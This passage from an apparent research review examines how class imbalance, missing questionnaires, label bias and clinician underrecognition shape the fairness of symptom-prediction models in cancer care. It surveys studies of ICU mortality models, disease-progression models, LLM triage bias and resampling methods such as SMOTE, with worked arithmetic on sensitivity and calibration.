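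These gaps are not universal. *Implementing an Inclusive, Multidisciplinary Supportive Care Model to Provide Integrated Care* found that completion of a screening form offered in several languages at an Asian cancer centre did not differ by language, but Malay patients had a completion rate 15% lower than Chinese patients. In *Using the Edmonton Symptom Assessment System (ESAS) to Describe Symptom Burden*, the 381 breast cancer patients who answered had similar incomes and education to the 168 who did not.

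Missing questionnaires can make a model less useful for one group even if its measured sensitivity is the same for both. Suppose a model needs an earlier questionnaire to make a prediction, and it finds 30% of severe cases among patients in each group who have completed one. If 79% of one group and 68% of the other have done so, and patients with severe symptoms answer as often as others, the model finds 24% of all severe cases in the first group and 20% in the second. Testing the model only on patients with completed questionnaires would give 30% for both groups.

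The effect is worse if one group's records are more likely to miss severe cases. For the groups in the table of predicted risks, suppose group A's records label a random half of its severe cases as not severe. A model trained on these records would halve the risks for group A to 20%, 5% and 1%. With the 25% threshold, it would flag nobody in A and miss all 100 severe cases, while still finding 24 of the 50 in B. In a model with more than three levels of risk, the number of severe cases found in A would fall less abruptly, but it would still fall.

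Class imbalance and a social disparity can combine in this way even if the model has no information on race or income, as long as it uses other variables that differ between the groups, such as postcode or preferred language. Bhati and colleagues' model used neither postcode nor preferred language, but it used the previous score, which would be missing more often for groups that tend to skip surveys.

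### Does a score of 7 mean the same for everyone?

Patients' own scores are free of clinicians' bias, but groups may use the scale differently. *Characterization of Clinical Symptoms by Race Among Women* (Hu, Chehal and colleagues, 2021) compared 918 White and 420 Black women with early-stage breast cancer who were about to start chemotherapy. White women more often reported fatigue (66% vs. 53%) and anxiety (65% vs. 46%), while Black women more often reported changes in appetite (26% vs. 18%).

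White and Black women had almost identical overall scores for physical symptoms, 44.7 and 44.5, on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Hu and colleagues found that two opposing differences almost cancelled out. Black women's circumstances, especially their lower neighbourhood incomes, were associated with scores 1.1 points higher, but White women reported scores 1.3 points higher than Black women in similar circumstances.

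The team interprets the 1.3-point gap as a difference in how the women reported symptoms, but it could also reflect real differences in symptoms, caused by something the study did not measure. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the gap is small compared with the variation between patients.

If the groups do report differently, a model's error rates would not reveal the problem, which is an example of label bias. Suppose patients in one group rate their pain 6 when other patients would rate the same pain 7. A model that predicted every score perfectly would predict a 6 for them, below the severe band, and they would not get an alarm. The test would show no errors because it treats the patients' own scores as correct.

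### What do clinicians miss without a model?

Bulls and colleagues cite *Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* (Laugsand, Sprangers and colleagues, 2010), a European study of 1,833 pairs of patients and their providers. The providers often underestimated severe pain, fatigue, nausea and other symptoms.

Patients' and physicians' reports can differ greatly for symptoms that clinicians cannot see. In a trial of chemotherapy for metastatic cancer, 63 of 127 patients reported pain after four weeks, but physicians recorded it for only 5, according to *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*. A more recent ovarian cancer study, *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, found that patients' and physicians' reports of fatigue agreed barely more often than they would by chance.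 These figures include mild symptoms, which a physician might notice but not write down.

Clinicians also miss more symptoms in some groups than in others. *Identifying Patients Whose Symptoms Are Underrecognized During Treatment With Breast Radiotherapy* (2022) compared questionnaires from 9,868 women at 29 Michigan practices with physicians' ratings from within three days. Physicians missed 31% of reports of moderate or severe pain and 51% of reports of frequent swelling. Black patients had 56% higher odds of underrecognition than White patients, and patients of other races had 52% higher odds. At 56% higher odds, if physicians missed a symptom in half of White patients who had one, they would miss one in about 61% of otherwise similar Black patients.

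Younger patients and those with male physicians were also more likely to have unrecognised symptoms. The study measured what physicians recorded, so it does not show whether patients received worse treatment as a result.

False beliefs about race may explain part of the gap in pain assessment. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 222 white medical students and residents in the United States, and about half endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Among students in the first two years of medical school, 40% believed that Black people have thicker skin, according to *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024).

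*Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that trainees who held such beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment. Trainees who did not hold them rated the Black patient's pain higher and recommended equally good treatment for both patients. The trainees assessed written cases, so the study shows how beliefs could affect care but not how often they do.

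Experienced staff may make similar assumptions. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) describes experiments, which included registered nurses, in which people assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. The researchers attributed this to beliefs about status and hardship, not to race itself. If they are right, clinicians might also underestimate the pain of poor patients of any race.

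Patients who expect doctors not to believe them may stop reporting pain. Black patients with hand problems described this experience in *Understanding Barriers to Surgical Care*, and one was tired of trying to convince doctors that the pain was bad enough for stronger medication. A low pain score can therefore reflect how clinicians responded to the patient's earlier reports of pain.

### When does the gap widen?

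The model's effect depends on what it adds to or replaces. Groups A and B have 100 and 50 severe cases per 1,000 patients, respectively. The table shows how many of these cases nobody finds in each group, and the difference between the groups.

| Situation | Missed without the model (A, B) | Gap | Missed with the model (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for future symptoms, and the model finds 30% in both groups | 100, 50 | 50 | 70, 35 | 35 |
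| Clinicians find 40% in A and 60% in B, and the model finds 30% of the rest | 60, 20 | 40 | 42, 14 | 28 |
| Clinicians find 50% in both, and the model finds 10% of the rest in A and 40% in B | 50, 25 | 25 | 45, 15 | 30 |
| Clinicians find 50% in both, and a model that finds 30% replaces them | 50, 25 | 25 | 70, 35 | 35 |
| Clinicians find 40% in A and 60% in B, and a model that finds 30% replaces them | 60, 20 | 40 | 70, 35 | 35 |

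In the top row, the model misses 70% of severe cases in both groups. It misses twice as many people in A as in B, but it still narrows the gap between them. A model with poor sensitivity can reduce a disparity if nobody would otherwise notice those symptoms early. The model also narrows the gap in the second row, because the group that clinicians serve worse has more cases left to find.

The gap widens in the third row because the model is much better at finding group B's cases, though both groups have fewer missed cases than before. The model could do worse on group A if group A's patients skip more questionnaires or if too few of them are in the training data.

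In the fourth row, the model is equally sensitive in both groups but less sensitive than the clinicians it replaces. Group A is harmed more only because it has more severe cases. Here, Bhati and colleagues' argument holds without any difference in accuracy between the groups. It requires that a disadvantaged group has more severe symptoms, as the Ontario studies found for poorer patients, and that clinicians rely on the model instead of asking patients. Automation bias could lead clinicians to do so even if the clinic intended the model only to add to their judgement.

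A smaller gap is not always an improvement. In the last row, the gap shrinks from 40 to 35, but both groups have more missed cases. This model would fail the stricter test that Goodman and colleagues propose, which requires every identifiable group, and especially a protected one, to be better off with the model than without it.

A hospital could describe the same model as reducing the disparity or leaving it unchanged, depending on whether it reports the absolute or the relative gap. In the top row, the absolute gap in missed cases falls from 50 people to 35, but group A has twice as many missed cases as group B both before and after.

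Better detection can close only the part of a gap that exists because clinicians don't know about a symptom. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, attribute the undertreatment of Black patients' pain to physicians both underestimating it and undertreating it once they recognise it. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes an emergency department study in which Black patients with broken limbs were less likely than white patients to receive painkillers, although they reported similar pain. A correct forecast would not have helped those patients, because the staff already had their pain scores.

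## What have studies of health-care models found about unequal performance?

Studies of symptom models seldom report how often the model misses severe cases in each social group. Most evidence on unequal performance therefore comes from models that predict other outcomes, such as deaths in intensive care, the severity of heart failure or the urgency of an emergency visit. Many of these models performed worse for some groups than others, but usually not because the outcome was rare. A few studies found no gap, or one in the opposite direction.

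### Missed deaths in intensive care

Death in intensive care is rare, like severe pain, and models often fail to predict it. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) examined a neural network that predicts whether a patient will die before leaving the hospital. It uses 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Harutyunyan and colleagues had built it on MIMIC-III, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital, and several dozen other teams had since used their work as a benchmark.

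Röösli and colleagues first repeated the original test on Boston patients. They then applied the unchanged model to 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford, and finally retrained it on Stanford's records.

| | Boston model, Boston patients | Boston model, Stanford patients | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays that ended in death | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
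| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Sensitivity | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 88.4% of the Boston stays, so the model's high accuracy can be misleading. About 116 of every 1,000 Boston stays ended in death, and the model flagged about 30 of these.

Röösli and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to class imbalance. However, like the original study, they flagged a patient only when the predicted risk was above 50%. If risk scores follow bell curves with the same spread among patients who die and patients who survive, a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.86 would catch about 29% of deaths at that cut-off, close to the 25.5% they found. With the cut-off at the base rate, the same model would catch about 78% of deaths, but it would raise about 200 false alarms per 1,000 stays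 instead of 19. A good model would therefore have roughly this low a sensitivity with a rare outcome and a 50% cut-off, so the result does not show that the imbalance kept the model from learning.

The study also found that, in the Boston test, the model was clearly worse at distinguishing who would die among patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than among privately insured patients, although the two groups had similar death rates (8.5% and 8.3%). This gap disappeared when the team applied the Boston model at Stanford, and returned when they retrained it there. Predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients in all three tests. The team found no notable difference between men and women in the first two tests.

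Class imbalance does not easily explain these gaps, because death was about as rare among Medicaid patients as among privately insured ones. Group under-representation might explain part of the gaps, since Black patients had under 10% of the Boston stays and under 6% of the Stanford stays. But Asian and Hispanic patients had even fewer stays in Boston, and the model did not perform as badly for them.

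The evidence on Black patients at Stanford is limited because the dataset contained only 354 of their stays, about 33 of which ended in death. The test of the retrained model used only some of these stays, so its result for Black patients depends on a small number of deaths.

Average predicted risks and rankings of patients by risk led to different conclusions about the model. At Stanford, the Boston model predicted an average risk of death of 7.0%, but 10.2% of stays ended in death, and it underestimated women's risk more than men's. After retraining, the average predicted risk was closest to the actual death rate for Black patients, even though the model was worse at identifying who would die in this group than in any other. A hospital that checked only average risks would have concluded that the model worked best for Black patients.

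Röösli and colleagues compared groups by AUROC and AUPRC but did not report sensitivity for each group. Their study therefore shows that the model missed most deaths and ranked patients by risk less accurately in some groups, but not that it missed a larger share of deaths in those groups. Both hospitals are affluent teaching hospitals, whose patients may differ from those elsewhere.

### Patients who look healthier than they are

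A model can underestimate how ill a group is because its members reach the clinic later or less often. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, studied this with a model in which every patient has a hidden disease severity that changes steadily over time:

severity at time t = severity at first visit + rate of progression × t.

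Clinicians see only noisy signs of this severity, such as blood tests, and only when the patient visits. The model allows some groups to be sicker at their first visit, get worse faster, or visit less often at the same severity. Chiang and colleagues proved that a model that leaves out any one of these three disparities will underestimate severity in the disadvantaged group and overestimate it in the others.

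Suppose a patient's blood test indicates a severity of 1, and the test's noise is as large as the usual variation between patients. The best estimate is then halfway between the test result and the average for the patient's group. If the average is 0.4 in group A and 0 in group B, the estimate is 0.7 for a patient in A and 0.5 for a patient in B. If the groups are the same size, a model that ignores them uses the overall average of 0.2 and estimates 0.6 for both patients, which is too low for the patient in A and too high for the patient in B.

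This resembles the shrinkage that makes symptom models underestimate high scores, but here the estimates shrink towards the wrong average. It would happen even if severe disease were common.

Visit frequency can be misleading in a similar way. Sicker patients generally visit more often, so a model learns to associate long gaps between visits with good health. It will overestimate the health of a sick patient who stays away because the clinic is far from home. A symptom model that used the number of completed questionnaires as a predictor could make the same mistake.

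Chiang and colleagues measured these errors on simulated patients, whose true severity they knew. The table shows the average error in units of the reference group's standard deviation at the first visit.

| Disparity that the model ignores | Error for the underserved group | Error for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Sicker at first visit | −0.89 | +1.02 |
| Faster progression | −0.04 | +0.20 |
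| Fewer visits when equally ill | −0.37 | +0.33 |

They then fitted the model to the records of 2,942 patients with one type of heart failure at a New York hospital system. It estimated that Black patients started care 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. Black patients also visited 10% less often than White patients with equally severe disease. A version that ignored all three disparities gave lower severity estimates to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and was less likely to place visits by Black or Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter.

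The direction of the change matches the theory, but nobody knows these patients' true severity. The estimates depend on the assumption that a given severity produces the same test results in every group. If a blood test ran higher in one group for a reason other than severity, the model would overestimate that group's severity. Chiang and colleagues could not drop the assumption, because without it the data would not determine the size of the disparities. They also did not check whether the patients who moved into the most severe quarter did worse afterwards.

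The high-risk group in this study made up a quarter of all visits, so the outcome was not rare. The study is relevant to symptom prediction because it shows how unequal access to care can cause underestimation that would remain even if researchers balanced the severity levels in the training data.

### Training on patients' own reports of pain

The models in the studies so far underestimate how sick a group is, but a model can also reveal severity that clinicians have missed. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the radiologists' grading scale might miss some of the damage.

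In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education. Much of the extra pain therefore appears to have a cause that is visible in the X-ray but not reflected in the standard grade.

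A network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have reproduced their omissions. The improvement came from changing the outcome that the network learned to predict, and it depended on having patients from varied racial and social backgrounds in the training data. Symptom models like that of Bhati and colleagues already have the advantage of learning from patients' own reports.

The study did not test whether patients would receive better treatment if doctors used the network's scores, or whether the network caught severe pain in individual patients. A model can account for much of the difference between two groups' averages and still predict individuals poorly. Chiang and colleagues cite the model in Pierson's study as one that gives useful insight into disparities despite fairly low predictive performance.

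### When the recorded outcome is the problem

The best-known case of racial bias in a health-care model also came from the choice of outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care, as *KAISEN* (2026) summarises. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because less money is spent on their care.

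Correcting the score would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model's overall performance figures did not reveal the problem because they measured how well it predicted cost.

Class imbalance did not cause this disparity, because the model would still have predicted cost if its designers had made high-cost patients as common as low-cost ones in the training data. The study is still important evidence of how predictions affect care, because real health systems were using the score to allocate help. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the score directed help away from sicker Black patients, but they did not measure how much those patients' health suffered as a result.

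Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) measured how often chest X-ray models labeled sick patients as healthy, an error called underdiagnosis that more closely resembles missing a symptom. According to *KAISEN*, underdiagnosis rates were highest for patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the overall AUROC was above 0.90. This study also did not identify class imbalance as the cause, because it compared error rates across groups without varying how common disease was in the training data.

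High overall accuracy can hide very low sensitivity in a subgroup. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists a group of men with a high body mass index for whom an imaging model had an accuracy of 89% but a sensitivity of only 10%. Its specificity was 95%, so about 7% of these men must have had the condition. The sensitivity estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points, which suggests that it is based on few cases. Some other subgroups with low sensitivity are less informative. One consists partly of images that the model had labelled negative, so it contains many missed cases by definition.

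*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) separates two possible sources of a gap in sensitivity between groups. The model may rank one group's patients less accurately, which lowers that group's AUROC. Or it may rank both groups equally well but predict lower risks for one group, so that a shared threshold misses more of that group's cases. Using 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye, the study attributed the race and gender gaps to the shared threshold. It found the same pattern in models pretrained on race-balanced data.

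A shared threshold had the same effect on the hypothetical groups A and B, so two groups can have an equal AUROC but unequal sensitivity.

### Language models in emergency triage

Since 2024, much of the research on unequal performance has moved to large language models, which generate text and can give medical advice. Researchers have tested whether these models are fair at triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They usually give a model the same case twice and change only the patient's sex, race or another detail, so a difference in symptoms cannot explain any difference between the two answers.

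*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms suggest raised pressure around the brain, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause. Wong presented the case to three models 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often the models recommended going to an emergency department.

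| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone, but they often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull with no known cause. The condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient appointments, although it can cause permanent loss of sight. For men, the models were more likely to suggest a possible tumour and recommend emergency care.

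The diagnosis explains only part of the difference. Gemini named this condition for just 27% of the 38-year-old men, yet it recommended emergency care for only a third of them.

This resembles the problem of reducing a set of probabilities to one predicted score. A young woman's most likely diagnosis may be the less urgent one, but a small chance of a tumour or a blood clot can still justify emergency care. The advice should depend on the risk of the dangerous conditions as well as on the most likely one. Wong did not examine the models' training data, so the study does not show whether rare cases in that data caused the behaviour.

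The study also used only one case. Asking a model the same question 30 times shows how consistently it answers, but not how it would treat 30 different patients. Wong chose small, cheap models because developers are most likely to build them into symptom checkers. The study did not compare the models' advice with that of doctors.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took over 9,000 visits to a Boston emergency department and created a second version of each with a different patient sex and first name. Five models rated the urgency of each version on a five-level scale. The two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. When one of the models rated identical text twice, its rating changed only 0.4% of the time.

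The direction of the changes also differed between models:

- **DeepSeek-V3.1** gave the female version the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version. It changed its rating in 12.0% of pairs, so about 8 pairs in every 100 put the woman at a disadvantage and about 4 put the man at one. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10.
- **Gemini-3-Flash** also tended to rate women as less urgent, by a ratio of 1.34.
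- **GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2** showed no clear direction.
- **Nemotron-3-Super** changed its rating most often, but was slightly more likely to put men at a disadvantage.

DeepSeek's ratings were still calibrated for both sexes. Of the patients it rated at level 3, 43% of the women and 43% of the men were later admitted or transferred, or died, and the largest gap between the sexes at any level was 1.3 percentage points. Unlike the swap test, which compares two versions of the same patient, calibration compares different patients who received the same rating. The net change in the swap test, about 4 patients in 100, is probably too small to shift these rates much, though it matters to those patients.

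Another 2026 study compared language models' choices with what later happened to patients. Jarrett and colleagues paired emergency patients from Stanford and Boston who seemed equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. The team asked three language models which patient should come first, then added a detail to the record and asked again. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that before the team added the detail, all three models chose the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

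*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising words, such as "active IV drug use" instead of "opioid use disorder", did more harm than neutral words for the same history, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

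Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful changes. This is one of the better-designed tests to find no such effect, because the researchers knew which patient had needed help sooner, but it does not rule out a disparity. If poorer patients' records more often describe them as frequent visitors, the models could disadvantage them without using any information about income. The study also compared pairs of patients, while a triage nurse has to order a whole waiting room.

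SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes *Disparity Laundering*, a paper by Wang, Wang and Yang that tested 20 teams drawn from five language models. The teams assessed a case of chest pain with and without the word "Black". They rated the Black patient as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. Most researchers worry about a racial difference in the opposite direction. The difference found here might help Black patients reach a doctor sooner, but it would also make other equally ill patients wait longer.

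Young and Matthews cite a systematic review by Omar and colleagues of 24 studies of medical language models, in which 93.7% reported gender bias and 90.9% reported racial bias. These percentages match 15 of 16 studies and 10 of 11, so most of the 24 probably did not test for both. The review's figures show that researchers usually find some difference when they look for one, but not how large the differences are or which group is worse off. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no difference.

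One of the largest tests, by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, used over 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux and found a small effect. The same case received a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional machine learning. The language models handled missing data better, but in some clinical situations their ratings depended on the patient's race and sex.

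### Has any study isolated class imbalance as the cause?

None of these studies isolated the effect of class imbalance. To do that, researchers would have to train the same kind of model several times, changing only the share of severe cases in the training data and keeping the number of patients from each group, the predictors and the quality of the records the same. If the gap in sensitivity between groups grew as severe cases became rarer, class imbalance would be a cause of the gap. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with a threshold below 50%.

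Existing studies cover only half of this experiment, either varying class imbalance or comparing patient groups. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2026) examined how class imbalance affects six kinds of model, using data from about 425,000 emergency visits and 200,000 intensive-care stays. The seven prediction tasks included diagnosis and length of stay. The performance of TabNet, a neural network, deteriorated most as the imbalance grew, and no kind of model was best on every task. Comparing patient groups was not among the study's aims. Röösli and colleagues, among others, compared groups but did not vary the imbalance.

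Different definitions of fairness conflict because base rates differ between groups, as in groups A and B. *KAISEN* attributes the conflict to "realistic class imbalance", but it would arise even if severe pain were common in both groups, affecting 40% of one and 60% of the other.

Evidence on treatment is also missing. Several studies compared predictions with real events, such as deaths in intensive care or deterioration after triage, but they applied the models to old records, so the models had no influence on those events. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a score in actual use but did not follow patients to see how lower scores affected them.

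A recent review of research on emergency triage, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), found the same gap in 27 studies published from 2010 to 2025. Across four of them, models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults had a pooled AUROC of 0.87. The reviewers projected that such models could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits but add 45 to 120 false alarms. Their findings on equity were also projections from assumptions, because the studies had not observed how the models affected different groups of patients.

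## Do the usual corrections for class imbalance help?

When a model misses too many severe cases, researchers often increase the share of those cases in the training data, as Bhati and colleagues did with SMOTE. Most of the evidence suggests that this makes the model flag more severe cases but doesn't make it better at telling them from the others. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case has much the same effect without distorting the predicted risks.

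### How the corrections work

Suppose again that 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients will have severe pain, and a team wants a training set with equal numbers of patients who will and won't.

Random oversampling copies the records of randomly chosen severe patients until there are 950 severe records, so each of the 50 severe patients appears about 19 times. Random undersampling keeps the 50 severe patients and a random 50 of the others, and discards the remaining 900.

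SMOTE, the method Bhati and colleagues used, creates artificial patients instead of copying real ones. It places each new patient between a severe patient and a similar one, at a distance set by a random number from 0 to 1. If the first patient is 50 years old with a previous pain score of 6, the second is 60 with a score of 8, and the random number is 0.3, the new patient is 53 with a score of 6.6. This makes less sense for categories such as sex. Between a man and a woman, basic SMOTE would assign a value 30% of the way from one to the other, so researchers have to round the result or use a variant of the method.

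Class weights multiply the model's error on each severe patient by 19 during training, without changing the data. For logistic regression, this is equivalent to including each severe patient in the data 19 times.

With threshold shifting, the team trains the model on the 1,000 real patients as usual and then lowers the risk cutoff for flagging a patient, for example from 50% to 5%.

### Why balanced data inflate the predicted risks

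Suppose 12 of every 100 patients with a certain combination of signs will have severe pain. If the team includes each severe patient's record 19 times in the training data, there will be 228 severe records for every 88 others. The model will then learn a risk of 228/316, or 72%, instead of 12%. Undersampling that keeps all the severe patients but only one in 19 of the others gives the same result.

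In general, 1:1 resampling multiplies the odds of severe pain by the ratio of other patients to severe patients, which is 950/50 = 19 in this clinic. The hypothetical model from earlier, with its three levels of risk, would change as follows:

| Patients | True risk | Risk after 1:1 resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 89% |
| 100 | 12% | 72% |
| 800 | 1% | 16% |
| Average | 5% | 29% |

The clinic would expect 290 patients with severe pain instead of 50. The order of the patients is the same, so the AUROC does not change.

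With a 50% threshold, the resampled model flags the 200 patients in the top two rows and finds 42 of the 50 severe cases. The original model flags the same 200 patients with a 5% threshold, because resampling turns a 5% risk into a 50% risk. A 5% threshold makes sense if missing a severe case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But here the ratio of 19 to 1 comes from how rare severe pain is, and nobody has judged how harmful a miss is.

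The inflated risks do more harm if the clinic chooses its own threshold. At a 10% threshold, net benefit is the number of severe cases found minus one for every nine false alarms. The original model finds 42 cases with 158 false alarms, so its net benefit is 42 − 158/9, or about 24 cases per 1,000 patients. The resampled model predicts a risk of at least 16% for everyone, so it flags all 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is 50 − 950/9, or about −56, which is worse than flagging nobody.

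To undo the inflation, the team can divide the predicted odds by 19. If q is the inflated risk,

corrected risk = q / (q + 19 × (1 − q)).

In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) propose a formula for correcting the predictions of models trained on artificially balanced data. For example, it turns an inflated risk of 72% back into 12%. They tested it in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The formula generally improved calibration and left the AUROC the same. Resampling and then applying the correction therefore usually gives about the same results as not resampling.

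The correction is less reliable for SMOTE because the synthetic patients differ from the real ones and the odds do not rise by a predictable factor.

### The evidence against resampling

The study of ovarian tumours by van den Goorbergh and colleagues confirms this arithmetic. Malignant tumours made up 19.2% of the training data, so balancing should have multiplied the predicted odds of malignancy by about 4.2. In the standard logistic regression models, the predicted odds were 3.7 (SMOTE) to 4.5 (undersampling) times too high. If the odds were 4.2 times too high, a woman with a true risk of 10% would have a predicted risk of about 32%.

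Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity about as much as resampling did, and the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At thresholds of 30% or more, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, because using them would have sent too many women to specialist surgeons.

The team also tried correcting the inflated risks in its simulations. This made the predicted risks right on average, but the models were still overconfident after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after random oversampling, with high risks too high and low risks too low. When undersampling left only about 25 patients in each class, standard logistic regression with 24 predictors failed to produce a stable model.

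Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found that models without any correction were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones, including when the algorithm was more flexible than logistic regression. They simulated 18 situations in which 50%, 20% or 2% of patients had the outcome. They combined six algorithms with four resampling methods or none, and trained the resulting 30 models on 2,000 simulated datasets per situation. The corrected models overestimated risk, and adjusting the risks afterwards did not always fix this.

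The effect of resampling on ranking depended on the algorithm. When 2% of patients had the outcome, every resampling method improved the AUROC of random forests and support vector machines but worsened that of XGBoost. Bhati and colleagues' model works much like XGBoost, so these simulations give little reason to expect that SMOTE helped it rank patients.

Uncorrected models had problems too. At 2%, their calibration varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next, probably because the training sets contained only about 36 patients with the outcome. Resampling cannot add information about them, since the copied and invented patients all derive from the same 36.

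In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) moved from simulations to real patients. They collected ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar that occurred in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They retrained models for each dataset, some with the original researchers' help, and changed only the class mix of the training data.

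| Method | Typical change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random oversampling | −0.002 |
| Random undersampling | −0.004 (could be chance) |
| SMOTE | −0.01 |

Calibration worsened more. The team measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (1 if the patient had it, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost had a Brier score of 0.027 without resampling, 0.043 with SMOTE, 0.162 with oversampling and 0.184 with undersampling. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a score of about 0.04.

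One model predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, of which fewer than 2% were low. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with so much data, discarding common cases may have helped the trees rank the rare ones. But the AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

The study tested only 1:1 resampling. Milder ratios, such as one severe case to four others, might distort the predicted risks less. The study also did not test whether recalibration would have corrected the resampled models.

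Some earlier research seemed to show that undersampling improves risk estimates. van den Goorbergh and colleagues discuss one such study, which found smaller errors among patients with the rare outcome. Any method that raises everyone's estimated risk will reduce errors in that group but increase them among all other patients. The weighted error of Bhati and colleagues has a similar flaw.

### A test on patients' own reports

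In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Unplanned Hospital Utilization and Chemotherapy Management*, Wójcik, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) compared ways of balancing the data. They used questionnaires and clinical records from 508 British patients starting cancer treatment to predict hospital admissions, urgent contact with the hospital, and changes to chemotherapy over 18 weeks. Admissions were the most imbalanced outcome, with 170 patients (33%) admitted.

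The team trained six kinds of model on the original data, on data oversampled before a fifth was set aside for testing, and on data with only the training part oversampled.

| | Original data | Oversampled before the split | Only training data oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC for admissions | 0.659 | 0.905 | 0.616 |
| Average AUROC, all models and outcomes | 0.536 | 0.671 | 0.533 |

The high figures in the middle column are misleading because oversampling before the split can put copies of the same patient in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can then score well by memorising patients, which would not help it predict outcomes for new patients in a clinic.

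When the team oversampled only the training data, the models flagged more patients but ranked them no better. For example, logistic regression with clinical variables identified 5% of admissions before oversampling and 41% after. Its positive predictive value fell from 67% to 37%, barely above the 33% of patients who were admitted. Its AUROC stayed close to 0.5, about what chance would give.

Wójcik and colleagues recommend balancing the training set and testing on the original data. Testing on the original data is sound, but balancing the training set did not improve ranking in their study. With only about 100 patients in each test set, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

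### The case for resampling

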